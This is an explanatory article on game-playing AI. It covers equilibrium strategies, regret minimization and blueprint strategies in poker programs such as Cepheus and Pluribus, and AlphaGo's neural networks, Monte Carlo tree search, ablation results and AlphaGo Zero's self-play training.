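# Blueprint strategies and real-time search in game-playing AI: Pluribus, AlphaGo and their successors

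## Games with hidden information and the two times at which a program can compute

A program that plays a board or card game can compute both before and during play. Before play, it can work out a strategy for the whole game, or train neural networks on practice games, and store the result. During play, it can search, which means working through possible continuations of the current situation to find a move that may be better than the stored one. Many of the strongest game-playing programs do both. AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2016, combined trained networks with search, as did the poker program DeepStack. Libratus and Pluribus, two poker programs from Carnegie Mellon University, combined search with a *blueprint strategy*, which is poker researchers' term for a coarse strategy for the entire game, computed beforehand.

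How a program should divide its computation between the time before a game and the time during it depends a good deal on what the players can see. In Go, a perfect-information game, both players see the whole board and every earlier move. Poker players hold private cards, which changes both what counts as good play and how a program can look for it. A very small poker game is enough to introduce the basic ideas, which come from game theory.

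### A poker game with two cards

*Stripped-down poker*, a tutorial for the game-theory software Gambit, describes a classroom game between two players, Alice and Bob, with a deck that holds equal numbers of Kings and Queens. Each player puts one dollar in the pot. Alice draws a card and looks at it without showing Bob. She can then fold, which gives Bob the pot, or bet by adding a dollar. If she bets, Bob can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by adding a dollar. If he calls, Alice shows her card and wins the pot if it is a King; otherwise Bob wins.

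All the possible ways to play this game form a *game tree*. The root is the random deal of the card, and each branch below it is an action by Alice or Bob. Each end of the tree has a payoff. Alice gains or loses two dollars if Bob calls, and one dollar if either player folds. The game is *zero-sum* because Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Bob acts at two places in the tree, after a bet with a King and after a bet with a Queen, but he cannot tell which one he is at. These two states form one *information set*, the set of all game states that a player cannot tell apart given what they have seen. Alice knows her card, so she has two information sets with one state in each. A *strategy* gives a probability for every available action at every information set. Bob's strategy is therefore a single number, the probability that he calls.

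No pair of fixed choices is stable here, so both players need to randomize. If Alice bets only her Kings, Bob should fold to every bet. If Bob always folds, Alice should bet her Queens too, and then Bob should start calling. Suppose Alice bets every King and bluffs with a fraction $b$ of her Queens. When Bob faces a bet, he loses one dollar by folding. If he calls, he loses two dollars to a King and wins two from a Queen, for an average of $(2b-2)/(1+b)$. Calling and folding are equally good for him when $b = 1/3$. With a Queen, Alice loses one dollar by folding and expects $1-3c$ from a bluff if Bob calls with probability $c$. Her two options are equally good when $c = 2/3$.

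With those numbers, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*. Alice wins a third of a dollar per hand on average. When Bob sees a bet, he should assign a probability of 3/4 to a King and 1/4 to a Queen. These probabilities over the hidden cards are called a *belief distribution*, and they depend on Alice's strategy as well as on the deck.

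The *exploitability* of a strategy is the difference between what the equilibrium strategy would earn and what this strategy earns against the opponent best suited to beat it. If Alice never bluffs, that opponent folds to every bet, and she averages zero. If she bluffs with every Queen, that opponent always calls, and she again averages zero. The equilibrium strategy would earn her a third of a dollar per hand, so both strategies have an exploitability of a third of a dollar per hand.

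### What an equilibrium guarantees, and for how many players

The common claim that an equilibrium strategy cannot lose is true only on average and over both seats taken together. In his seat alone, Bob loses a third of a dollar per hand at this equilibrium.

When Bob plays his equilibrium strategy, Alice cannot raise her average above 1/3 by changing hers. Every dollar she wins comes from Bob, so his strategy caps his average loss at 1/3. By the same reasoning, Alice's equilibrium strategy earns her an average of at least 1/3 whatever Bob does. Someone who alternates seats and plays the equilibrium in both therefore averages at least 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 per pair of hands. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, proves the general version, which rests on John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. By that theorem, the most that one side can guarantee itself in a two-player zero-sum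 game is exactly what the other side can hold it to.

This is only a minimum, and it can be low. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each gesture a third of the time, which only ties on average, even against someone who always plays Rock. In the two-card game, if Alice never bluffs, she still earns her 1/3 against the equilibrium Bob, because he still calls her Kings two times in three. To exploit this, he would have to leave the equilibrium and fold, which would make him exploitable too. Other mistakes do cost Alice money. Folding a King against the equilibrium Bob costs her 8/3 dollars.

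With three or more players, the argument fails because "she cannot gain" no longer implies "he cannot lose". A third player can win what he loses. If one opponent changes strategy, the equilibrium player may lose while the other opponent gains, and the definition of equilibrium does not rule this out.

Players who each compute an equilibrium alone can also fail to coordinate. *The Lemonade Stand Game*, the website of a programming contest, describes three sellers who each choose one of twelve places around an island, arranged like the numbers on a clock, while every customer walks to the nearest stand. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*, by Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, describes the contest as a test of how to cooperate, and with whom. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, the 2019 paper in which Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, uses a simpler version in which the players choose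 points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every equilibrium spaces the players evenly, and there are infinitely many of these. For three players on a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 form one equilibrium, 1, 5 and 9 another, and 2, 6 and 10 a third. If each player follows a different one, they may choose 12, 5 and 10. Two of them are then only two hours apart, and the player at 10 would much rather be at half past eight. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

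Finding an equilibrium is also harder outside two-player zero-sum games, for which efficient algorithms exist. Brown and Sandholm knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because adding a dummy player whose payoff cancels the total of the other two turns any two-player game into one. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on any game-theoretic definition of the right strategy. They aimed instead for a program that consistently beats strong humans, which is a reasonable goal but can only be tested empirically.

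### Regret matching and counterfactual regret minimization

Larger games cannot be solved with the kind of algebra used to work out Alice's bluffs. Poker programs instead approximate an equilibrium by *self-play*, in which the program plays against copies of itself and shifts its strategy towards whatever would have done better. The rule for the shift usually derives from regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000.

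*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains regret matching with Rock-Paper-Scissors played for a dollar a game. A player chooses Rock, the opponent chooses Paper, and the player loses a dollar. Paper would have tied, which is one dollar better, and Scissors would have won, which is two dollars better. The *regret* for an action is what it would have earned minus what the player did earn, so the regrets for Rock, Paper and Scissors are 0, 1 and 2. Regret matching sets the probability of each action in the next game in proportion to its positive regret, which gives 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

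Suppose the player now draws Scissors and meets Rock. The new regrets are 1, 2 and 0, the running totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next strategy is 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. In general, if $R^T(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$ after $T$ rounds and $R^{T,+}(a)$ is the same number with negative values set to zero, then

$$\sigma^{T+1}(a) = \frac{R^{T,+}(a)}{\sum_{a'} R^{T,+}(a')}$$

and the player chooses uniformly at random if no regret is positive.

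Regret matching is a poor way to play against a live opponent, since anyone who knows the rule can predict each shift and exploit it. But it works very well as a method of computation. When both players in a two-player zero-sum game use it, their *average* strategies over all rounds converge to a Nash equilibrium. Their latest strategies need not converge, which Neller and Lanctot call the most commonly misunderstood point.

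Rock-Paper-Scissors has one decision per player. *Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and three co-authors introduced in 2007, extends the method to games with many decisions by running regret matching separately at every information set. The regret for action $a$ at information set $I$ is

$$r(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\,\bigl[u_i(h,a) - u_i(h)\bigr]$$

Here $h$ ranges over the game states in the set, $u_i(h)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff from $h$ onwards under the current strategies, and $u_i(h,a)$ is the same payoff if the player takes action $a$ at $h$. The weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability of reaching $h$ if player $i$ always chooses the actions that lead there, so it depends only on chance and the other players. The regret is called "counterfactual" because of this assumption about player $i$'s earlier choices.

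When the method is applied to the two-card game, Alice and Bob begin by choosing every action with probability 1/2. Bob then faces a bet from a King with weight 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and from a Queen with the same weight. Calling is worth −2 against the King and +2 against the Queen, for a weighted total of 0. Folding totals −1/2, and his current mixture totals −1/4. His regrets are therefore +1/4 for calling and −1/4 for folding, so in the second iteration he calls every bet. When Alice holds a Queen, bluffing loses half a dollar on average, because Bob folds half the time, while folding loses a dollar. Her regrets are +1/8 for bluffing and −1/8 for folding, so in the second iteration she always bluffs. But Bob now always calls, so each bluff loses two dollars. After the second iteration her total regrets are 1/8 for bluffing and 3/8 for folding, so she next bluffs with a quarter of her Queens.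 The current strategies keep swinging, but their averages approach 1/3 for Alice's bluffing with a Queen and 2/3 for Bob's calling.

CFR stores a table with two running totals for each action at each information set, one for the regret and one for the average strategy. Some variants save time by sampling parts of the game tree in each iteration, but they still need the table, and its size limits which games a program can handle entirely in advance.

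### Limit hold'em: everything in advance

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and all players share up to five face-up cards. There are up to four rounds of betting, and two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, start the pot. "Heads-up" means that two players are playing. In *limit* hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises.

Heads-up limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> information sets, or 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> after merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits, according to Johanson's *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013). A standard version of CFR would have needed 523 terabytes of memory, which Johanson judged intractable on conventional hardware but conceivable in the future.

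It took two years. In January 2015 Johanson and three colleagues announced that they had essentially solved the game. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives an extended account. The team used a variant called CFR+, which never lets an action's total regret fall below zero, so that an action with a long bad record comes back into use as soon as it does well. They also compressed the tables by a factor of about thirteen and spread them over the disks of a 200-computer cluster. The computation made 1,579 passes through the entire game tree in 68.5 days and used 900 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). They named the program Cepheus.

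Its exploitability is 0.986 mbb/game, or 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A game is *weakly solved* when somebody has found a strategy that achieves the value of the game from the starting position. The team used *essentially* to mean that a lifetime of play could not distinguish the strategy from an exact equilibrium with 95 percent confidence. A person who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years plays about sixty million hands. If the strategy's exploitability is below about 1 mbb/game, luck would still obscure its losses over that many hands, even against a person who always made the most damaging reply.

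Limit hold'em has fewer game states than checkers, which another team had already solved in 2007, but its hidden cards make it harder to solve. In a perfect-information game, a program can work out the best play from a position without knowing how the players reached it. With hidden cards, the best play in one situation depends on the strategies used in others, so Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for the whole game tree at once.

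Researchers also used Cepheus to evaluate older programs, and the results showed that judging a poker program by its matches can be misleading. The 2008 version of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition entry, had an exploitability of 267 mbb/game. The 2009 version was much more exploitable, at 441 mbb/game, yet it lost to Cepheus by 19 mbb/game, compared with 23 for the 2008 version. Cepheus is not designed to exploit its opponents' weaknesses, so a program can have large ones and lose little because of them.

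### No-limit hold'em: too many decisions to store

In *no-limit* hold'em, a player may bet any whole-dollar amount from a minimum up to everything they have left. Johanson calculated the exact sizes of the versions used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table compares two of them with the limit game. A yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

| Two-player game | Information sets | Memory for standard CFR |
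|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 523 terabytes |
| No-limit, blinds of 1 and 2 dollars, stacks of 400 dollars | 1.39 × 10<sup>48</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> yottabytes |
| No-limit, blinds of 50 and 100 dollars, stacks of 20,000 dollars | 6.38 × 10<sup>161</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>138</sup> yottabytes |

The usual figure for heads-up no-limit hold'em, about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, comes from the last row and is somewhat misleading. Players start with 200 big blinds in both no-limit games. The larger game has about 10<sup>113</sup> times as many decision points only because a stack of 20,000 dollars allows many more whole-dollar bets than a stack of 400. Hardly any of the extra bets matter, and Johanson saw little benefit in distinguishing a bet of 99 dollars from one of 101 when the stack is 20,000. The same reasoning underlies *abstraction*, which shrinks a game by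 dropping some actions and treating similar situations as identical. Even the smaller no-limit game, however, has too many decision points to store in a table.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) conclude in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that the method that worked for limit hold'em cannot extend to no-limit. The standard substitute was to solve an abstraction in advance and use the solution as a blueprint for the real game. This blueprint is usable but may be far from an equilibrium of the real game. Programs have since beaten top professionals at no-limit hold'em, but the game has not been solved. Beating the best humans shows that a strategy is better than theirs, but it doesn't show how much a perfectly chosen opponent could win against it. The game is too large for anyone to run the full calculation that gave Cepheus its 0.986.

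Computing during play is useful because any one hand reaches very little of the game tree. In limit hold'em, a player makes at most twelve decisions in a hand, while a table covering the whole game has some 300 trillion entries. In no-limit, the table is vastly larger, but a typical hand isn't longer. Schmid makes the general point that a program that computes everything in advance has to prepare for every situation, whereas search can spend all its computation on the one that came up. During a hand, the program can ignore every branch that contradicts the shared cards and the bets so far. It can then treat the remaining branches in much finer detail, with more bet sizes and fewer hands grouped together.

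Search during play has to finish within seconds, and early in a game the remaining tree is too large to follow to the end. The search therefore stops at some depth, at points called *leaf nodes*, and uses an estimated value in place of the rest of the game. In chess or Go, the estimate measures how good a board position is if both sides play well from there. With hidden cards, a leaf's value is harder to estimate because it also depends on the strategy the players used to reach it. A good estimate requires a lot of knowledge about how the game tends to continue, which a program cannot gather in the time it has to move. The program needs to have that knowledge before play begins, as a trained network or as a blueprint for the whole game.

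The argument doesn't establish how much the blueprint and search each contribute. A very good blueprint might leave little for search to improve, and a crude one might be good enough if the program searches enough. Only measurements on actual programs can settle where the balance lies and whether hidden information changes it.

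## AlphaGo: networks trained in advance, tree search during play

The balance between preparation and search is easiest to measure in a game without hidden information, such as Go, and DeepMind published unusually detailed tests of its Go program, AlphaGo. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimated that a typical game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each. This gives roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible sequences of moves, too many for any program to search.

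A program can save work by stopping at leaf nodes and estimating the outcome there, and by considering only plausible moves. Chess programs had long used handwritten formulas to estimate who was winning, but many researchers thought that writing a good formula for Go was infeasible. DeepMind trained two networks from examples before play to provide both shortcuts for AlphaGo. The *policy network* gives a probability to every legal move in a position, and the *value network* estimates the outcome. They serve the same role as a blueprint strategy in poker, except that a network can respond to positions that nobody has stored in a table.

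### Learning to choose moves

The team first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between highly ranked players on KGS, an online Go server. For each position, the network received a description of the board, including the colour of each stone and how close each group was to capture. Training adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigned a higher probability to the move the human played. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

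The most accurate configuration predicted the human move in 57.0 percent of positions not seen in training. The best result from any other research group was 44.4 percent. AlphaGo itself used a smaller, faster network that scored 55.4 percent.

Predicting what a person would play is not the same as winning, so the team made a copy of this network and improved it by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because training against a single opponent might have taught it to beat only that one. Each game ended with a result $z$ of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and the team then changed the weights $\rho$ according to

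$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

where $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the move $a_t$ it chose in position $s_t$. After a win, the update makes every move that the network played in that game more probable. After a loss, it makes them all less probable. This is crude, since a lost game can contain many good moves, but good moves appear more often in wins than in losses, and the errors average out over enough games. The team used 1.28 million games, which took a day on 50 GPUs.

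The improved network won more than 80 percent of its games against the human-trained one. It also won 85 percent against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations before each move. The network picked each move at random according to its own probabilities, without any search. An earlier network, which some of the same researchers had trained only on human games, had won 11 percent of its games against Pachi.

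### Condensing 30 million games into a value network

The value network was meant to estimate who would win from a given position if the improved policy network played both sides. A program can measure this directly by playing out many simulated continuations, called *rollouts*, and averaging the results. But the policy network needed about 3 milliseconds per move, so a 150-move rollout would take nearly half a second, far too slow for a search that must examine thousands of positions in a few seconds.

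The team therefore did this work in advance. They first trained the network on complete human games, but it largely memorised their results. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a network can do well in training by recognising the game and recalling who won. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between its prediction and the result, was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

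To prevent this, the team generated 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game. For each game, the program drew a random turn number between 1 and 450. The human-trained network chose the moves before that turn, and the program then played a random legal move to make the positions more varied. The improved network played both sides for the rest of the game. The program kept only the position just after the random move and the game's final result. After a week of training on these pairs, the network's error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so it had memorised very little.

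These self-play games involved no tree search; the program drew each move from a network's probabilities. The part of each game after the kept position was in effect a single rollout with the strong policy, and the value network was trained on the results of 30 million of these. When Silver and colleagues tested it on positions from human games, one evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts with the strong policy and used 15,000 times less computation. This ratio is roughly what one would expect, because the test averaged 100 rollouts per position, and 100 rollouts of 150 moves each require 15,000 network evaluations, compared with one for the value network.

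### The fast rollout policy

AlphaGo still used rollouts during play, but with a much simpler policy that was not a deep network. This *fast rollout policy* scored each possible move by looking up small patterns of stones, mainly in the three-by-three area around the move and in a diamond of twelve points around the opponent's last move. The team fitted the weights of these patterns to 8 million positions from human games played on a second server.

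The rollout policy predicted the human move only 24.2 percent of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network. Using it, a single processor thread could play about a thousand complete games per second from an empty board. The value network was consistently more accurate than an average of 100 of these fast rollouts, but the component tests show why AlphaGo kept them.

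### The four steps of Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo used a form of *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces the method to 1990s experiments in which programs chose Go moves by playing random games to the end and averaging the results. These programs played better than chance but not well. Coulom's method added a tree that grows as the simulations proceed and directs later simulations towards the moves that have done best. Within a few years, Go programs improved from middling to strong amateur level, and then mostly stalled.

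The root of the search tree was the current position. For every move $a$ from a position $s$, AlphaGo stored a prior probability $P(s,a)$ from the policy network, the number of simulations $N(s,a)$ that had passed through the move, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of those simulations. Values ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Each simulation had four steps.

The first step is *selection*. Starting from the root, the program repeatedly chooses the move with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + u(s,a)$, where

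$$u(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The sum is the number of earlier simulations through all moves $b$ from the position, and $c$ is a constant, which AlphaGo set to 5. The term $u$ is a bonus for exploration. It increases with the probability that the policy network assigns to a move and shrinks as the move receives more visits. Early in a search, the bonus dominates and the simulations mostly follow the policy network, but later the averages matter more.

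Selection continues until it reaches a leaf node, a position at the edge of the tree. The second step, *expansion*, adds new positions to the tree at that point. AlphaGo expanded a branch only after its visits reached a threshold, which started at 40 and was adjusted to match the speed of the program's GPUs. The policy network then supplied prior probabilities for the moves from the new position. Until these were ready, the program used placeholder probabilities from a faster policy based on patterns.

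In the third step, *evaluation*, the program estimates the value of the leaf position $s_L$. AlphaGo did this in two ways and combined them:

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v(s_L) + \lambda z_L$$

Here $v(s_L)$ is the value network's estimate, and $z_L$ is the result (+1 or −1) of one fast rollout from the leaf to the end of the game. The mixing constant $\lambda$ was 0.5, so the two counted equally.

In the last step, *backup*, the program returns along the path to the root, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new evaluation in that move's average.

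When time ran out, AlphaGo played the most-visited move from the root rather than the one with the highest average. A move gets many visits only if it keeps doing well, while a high average can come from a few lucky simulations. AlphaGo then kept the part of the tree below the move it had played and continued searching while its opponent was thinking.

### One selection step with numbers

Suppose a position has only three legal moves and 100 simulations have already passed through it. The numbers in this example are invented, but the constants are AlphaGo's.

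| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Bonus $u$ | $Q + u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 79 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.3 | 14 | −0.40 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.1 | 7 | −0.30 | 0.625 | 0.325 |

For move B, the bonus is 5 × 0.3 × √100 / (1 + 14) = 1. Move A has done much better so far, but the program selects B because 14 visits is a low count for a move with a prior of 0.3.

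Suppose the simulation reaches a leaf that the value network scores at −0.2, and the rollout from there is a loss. The leaf evaluation is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.6. After backup, B has 15 visits and an average of −0.413, and its total falls to 0.529. A's total has risen slightly to 0.577 because its bonus grows with the number of simulations through the position, so the next simulation selects A. If the rollout had been a win, the leaf evaluation would have been +0.4 and B's total would have been 0.596, so the next simulation would have selected B again.

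A single rollout can therefore redirect the search, even though its result is nearly random in an even position. The effect is temporary because each later result changes the average less. In a game like Go, MCTS converges to optimal play as the number of simulations grows without limit, but with a few seconds per move, its play depends heavily on the quality of the priors and leaf evaluations.

AlphaGo ran many simulations at once, and threads that read the same statistics would all have followed the same path. While a simulation was in progress, the program recorded three imaginary losses for each move on its path to push other threads towards different moves. It removed these losses when the real result arrived.

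### What each component contributed

Silver and colleagues measured how much AlphaGo's components contributed to its strength by switching them off and playing the resulting programs against each other and against other Go programs. Every version had 5 seconds per move on the same machine, with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher than its opponent scores about 75 percent. Versions without a policy network used the pattern-based placeholders as priors throughout.

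| Source of priors | Leaf evaluation | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Policy network | Rollouts only | 2416 |
| Policy network | Value network only | 2177 |
| Patterns | Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Patterns | Value network only | 1655 |
| Patterns | Rollouts only | 1457 |
| Policy network | None (no search) | 1517 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest of the other programs, had a rating of 1929. The policy network alone was rated lower, but adding the full search raised its rating by 1,373 points. Search using only patterns and rollouts was also far weaker than the combination, scoring 60 points below the policy network alone.

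How much each component adds to AlphaGo's strength depends on which others are present. Rollouts added 713 Elo points to a search that had both networks, but 422 to one that had the value network and patterns. The policy network added 959 points to a search that evaluated positions by rollouts, and 522 to one that used the value network. The percentage of AlphaGo's strength credited to search therefore depends on the order in which the parts are added.

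Rollouts alone also scored higher than the value network alone, although the value network evaluated single positions more accurately. The gap of 239 Elo points probably overstates the difference. It would normally mean a score of about 80 percent, but in games between the two versions, the one with rollouts won only 61 percent (95 percent confidence interval 52 to 69). Elo ratings summarise results against many opponents, and a program can do better or worse against a particular opponent than the ratings predict.

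AlphaGo played best when it combined the value network with rollouts, winning at least 95 percent of its games against each version that used only one of them. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two complement each other because the value network approximates the outcome of strong play, whereas a rollout follows weak play to a final position and scores it exactly. Using both also added little computing time, because the rollouts ran on CPUs while the networks ran on GPUs. This result applies to the networks of 2016 rather than to Go in general, since DeepMind's next system, AlphaGo Zero, used no rollouts and was much stronger.

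### A weaker policy that guided search better

AlphaGo's search took its priors from the policy network trained on human games, even though a version improved through self-play beat that network in more than 80 percent of their games. The team had tried both, and AlphaGo was stronger with the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest this may be because people choose among a range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

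The selection formula shows why this could matter. In the three-move example, the prior of 0.3 gave move B a bonus of 1 after 14 visits. If a more confident network had given B a prior of 0.01, the bonus would have been 0.03, too small for the search to select B. If B were in fact the best move, the search would take far longer to find it. A network that guides a search mainly needs to give the best move a high enough prior for the search to explore it, while a network that plays alone has to rank that move first.

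This account is plausible but untested. Silver and colleagues give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear, and Plaat writes that the reasons need more work. The value network, by contrast, worked better when it was based on the stronger policy's games than on those of the human-trained policy. This makes sense because a value estimate should reflect how the game will go if both sides play well.

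Speed was a second reason why a network that played better alone could help the search less. The team tested a larger policy network that evaluated each position in all eight rotations and reflections and averaged the outputs. It won 69 percent of its games against AlphaGo's own policy network without search but only 5 percent inside the search, because each evaluation took more than eleven times as long and the program could examine far fewer positions. With a single orientation, the same larger network took about one and a half times as long as AlphaGo's and won 55 percent inside the search.

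### More hardware, with diminishing returns

In separate tests at 2 seconds per move, the team varied the hardware. On a single machine with 48 CPUs and 40 search threads, going from one GPU to two added 557 rating points, going from two to four added 112, and going from four to eight added only 40. The gains from adding search threads also shrank, but more gradually. With eight GPUs, the rating rose from 2203 with one thread to 2665 with eight and 2890 with forty.

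The team also built a distributed version, in which one computer kept the search tree and sent positions to many others for rollouts and network evaluations.

| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (single machine) | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

The largest system had 40 times as many CPUs and 35 times as many GPUs as the single machine, and its rating was 278 Elo points higher. The last increase, from 176 GPUs to 280, added 28 of those points. That gain is uncertain because the larger system won 53 percent of its games against the 176-GPU system, with a confidence interval of 39 to 67 percent.

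Silver and colleagues list the standard single-machine program at 2890 in both the 2-second and the 5-second results, so these tests don't measure the effect of the extra three seconds of thinking time on playing strength.

AlphaGo gained much more from its first increase in search than from later ones. Going from one search thread to forty on a single machine raised its rating by 687 Elo points, while then multiplying its GPUs by 35 added 278. Removing the value network from the forty-thread program lowered its rating by 474 points, so the better evaluation mattered more at that level than a much bigger computer, but less than the earlier increase in search.

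### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It also won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone started with four extra stones on the board, a large handicap.

In October 2015, AlphaGo played its first match against a professional, Fan Hui, who had won the European championship in each of the previous three years. DeepMind used the distributed version, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with shorter time limits, which both sides had agreed would not count. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in this match than Deep Blue had in its chess match against Garry Kasparov. It relied on its networks to choose which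 positions to examine and to judge them more accurately.

In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in Seoul. Lee later wrote in *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory. AlphaGo won all but the fourth of the five games, and every game ended in resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

The program that beat Lee differed somewhat from the one DeepMind had described in January 2016. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, its networks were larger and had trained for longer, and it ran on 48 of Google's specialised neural-network chips. In a later tournament at 5 seconds per move, this version had a rating of 3739, compared with 3144 for the one that played Fan Hui. No separate tests show how much of the gain came from each change.

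One of the changes was to use search in training as well as in play. The policy network alone had played the games used to train the earlier version's value network. For the match against Lee, the team used fast games played by the full AlphaGo program, including its search. They then repeated the procedure several times, using each improved program to produce the training games for the next value network.

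## AlphaGo Zero: search in training as well as in play

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used search to train both its choice of moves and its evaluation of positions, and needed no human games. Silver and colleagues started from a network with random weights. The network's input was the colour to play and the stones on the board at the current turn and each of the seven before it. Apart from the rules and the symmetries of the board, the program had no built-in knowledge of Go.

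AlphaGo Zero also merged the two networks into one. For a position $s$, the network outputs a vector $\mathbf{p}$ of move probabilities and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

### Training a network to imitate its own search

The program plays against itself and runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations before each move. The search selects moves by much the same formula as AlphaGo's, using $\mathbf{p}$ for the priors and $v$ to evaluate leaf nodes. When it ends, the program converts the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

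$$\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

When the *temperature* $\tau$ is 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most-visited move. AlphaGo Zero used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, to vary the games, and a temperature near zero after that. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root, so that the search would sometimes try moves to which the network gave low probabilities.

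The search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ usually favour better moves than $\mathbf{p}$ does, because the search has examined the replies. In the three-move AlphaGo example above, the priors were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the visits were 79, 14 and 7. At a temperature of 1, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is therefore 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07. Training moves the network's output towards these numbers, so next time it will give the first move a higher probability before any search begins.

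Every position in a finished game becomes a training example consisting of the position, its search probabilities and the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network output 0.2 and the player won, it equals 0.64. The second term is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. In the three-move example, it starts at 0.73 and can fall to 0.65. The last term, in which $c$ was 0.0001, discourages large weights, which helps to prevent memorisation.

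The improved network then guides the next round of searches. They start from better priors and evaluate leaves more accurately, so they find better moves than the previous searches and give the network a new target to imitate. The original AlphaGo's self-play training made every move in a won game more probable, whether good or bad. In AlphaGo Zero, the search gives each position its own target, so a good move can become more probable even if the player lost the game.

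The neural network was not guaranteed to improve with every iteration of this loop, so DeepMind added a check. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and had to win more than 55 percent of them to replace it in generating training games. In practice, learning progressed smoothly. ReBeL and Student of Games later adapted the loop to games with hidden information, where a position alone does not determine its value.

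### No rollouts, and a different network

AlphaGo Zero evaluated leaves with its network alone, without the rollouts that had been worth 713 Elo points to AlphaGo in the 2016 tests. Silver and colleagues did not test AlphaGo Zero with rollouts put back, and the closest comparison, with AlphaGo Master, does not isolate their effect. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, had the same kind of network and training algorithm but kept the rollouts, the handwritten input features and an initial phase of training on human games. Its rating was 4858, against 5185 for AlphaGo Zero.

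The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0 in a match. The program rated 5185 came from a second run, which used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games.

The network design contributed to this as well as the training loop. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games and used each in AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo's older design with a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of earlier ones, gained more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks gained about 600 more. Together, these gains are a large part of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and the version of AlphaGo that played Lee.

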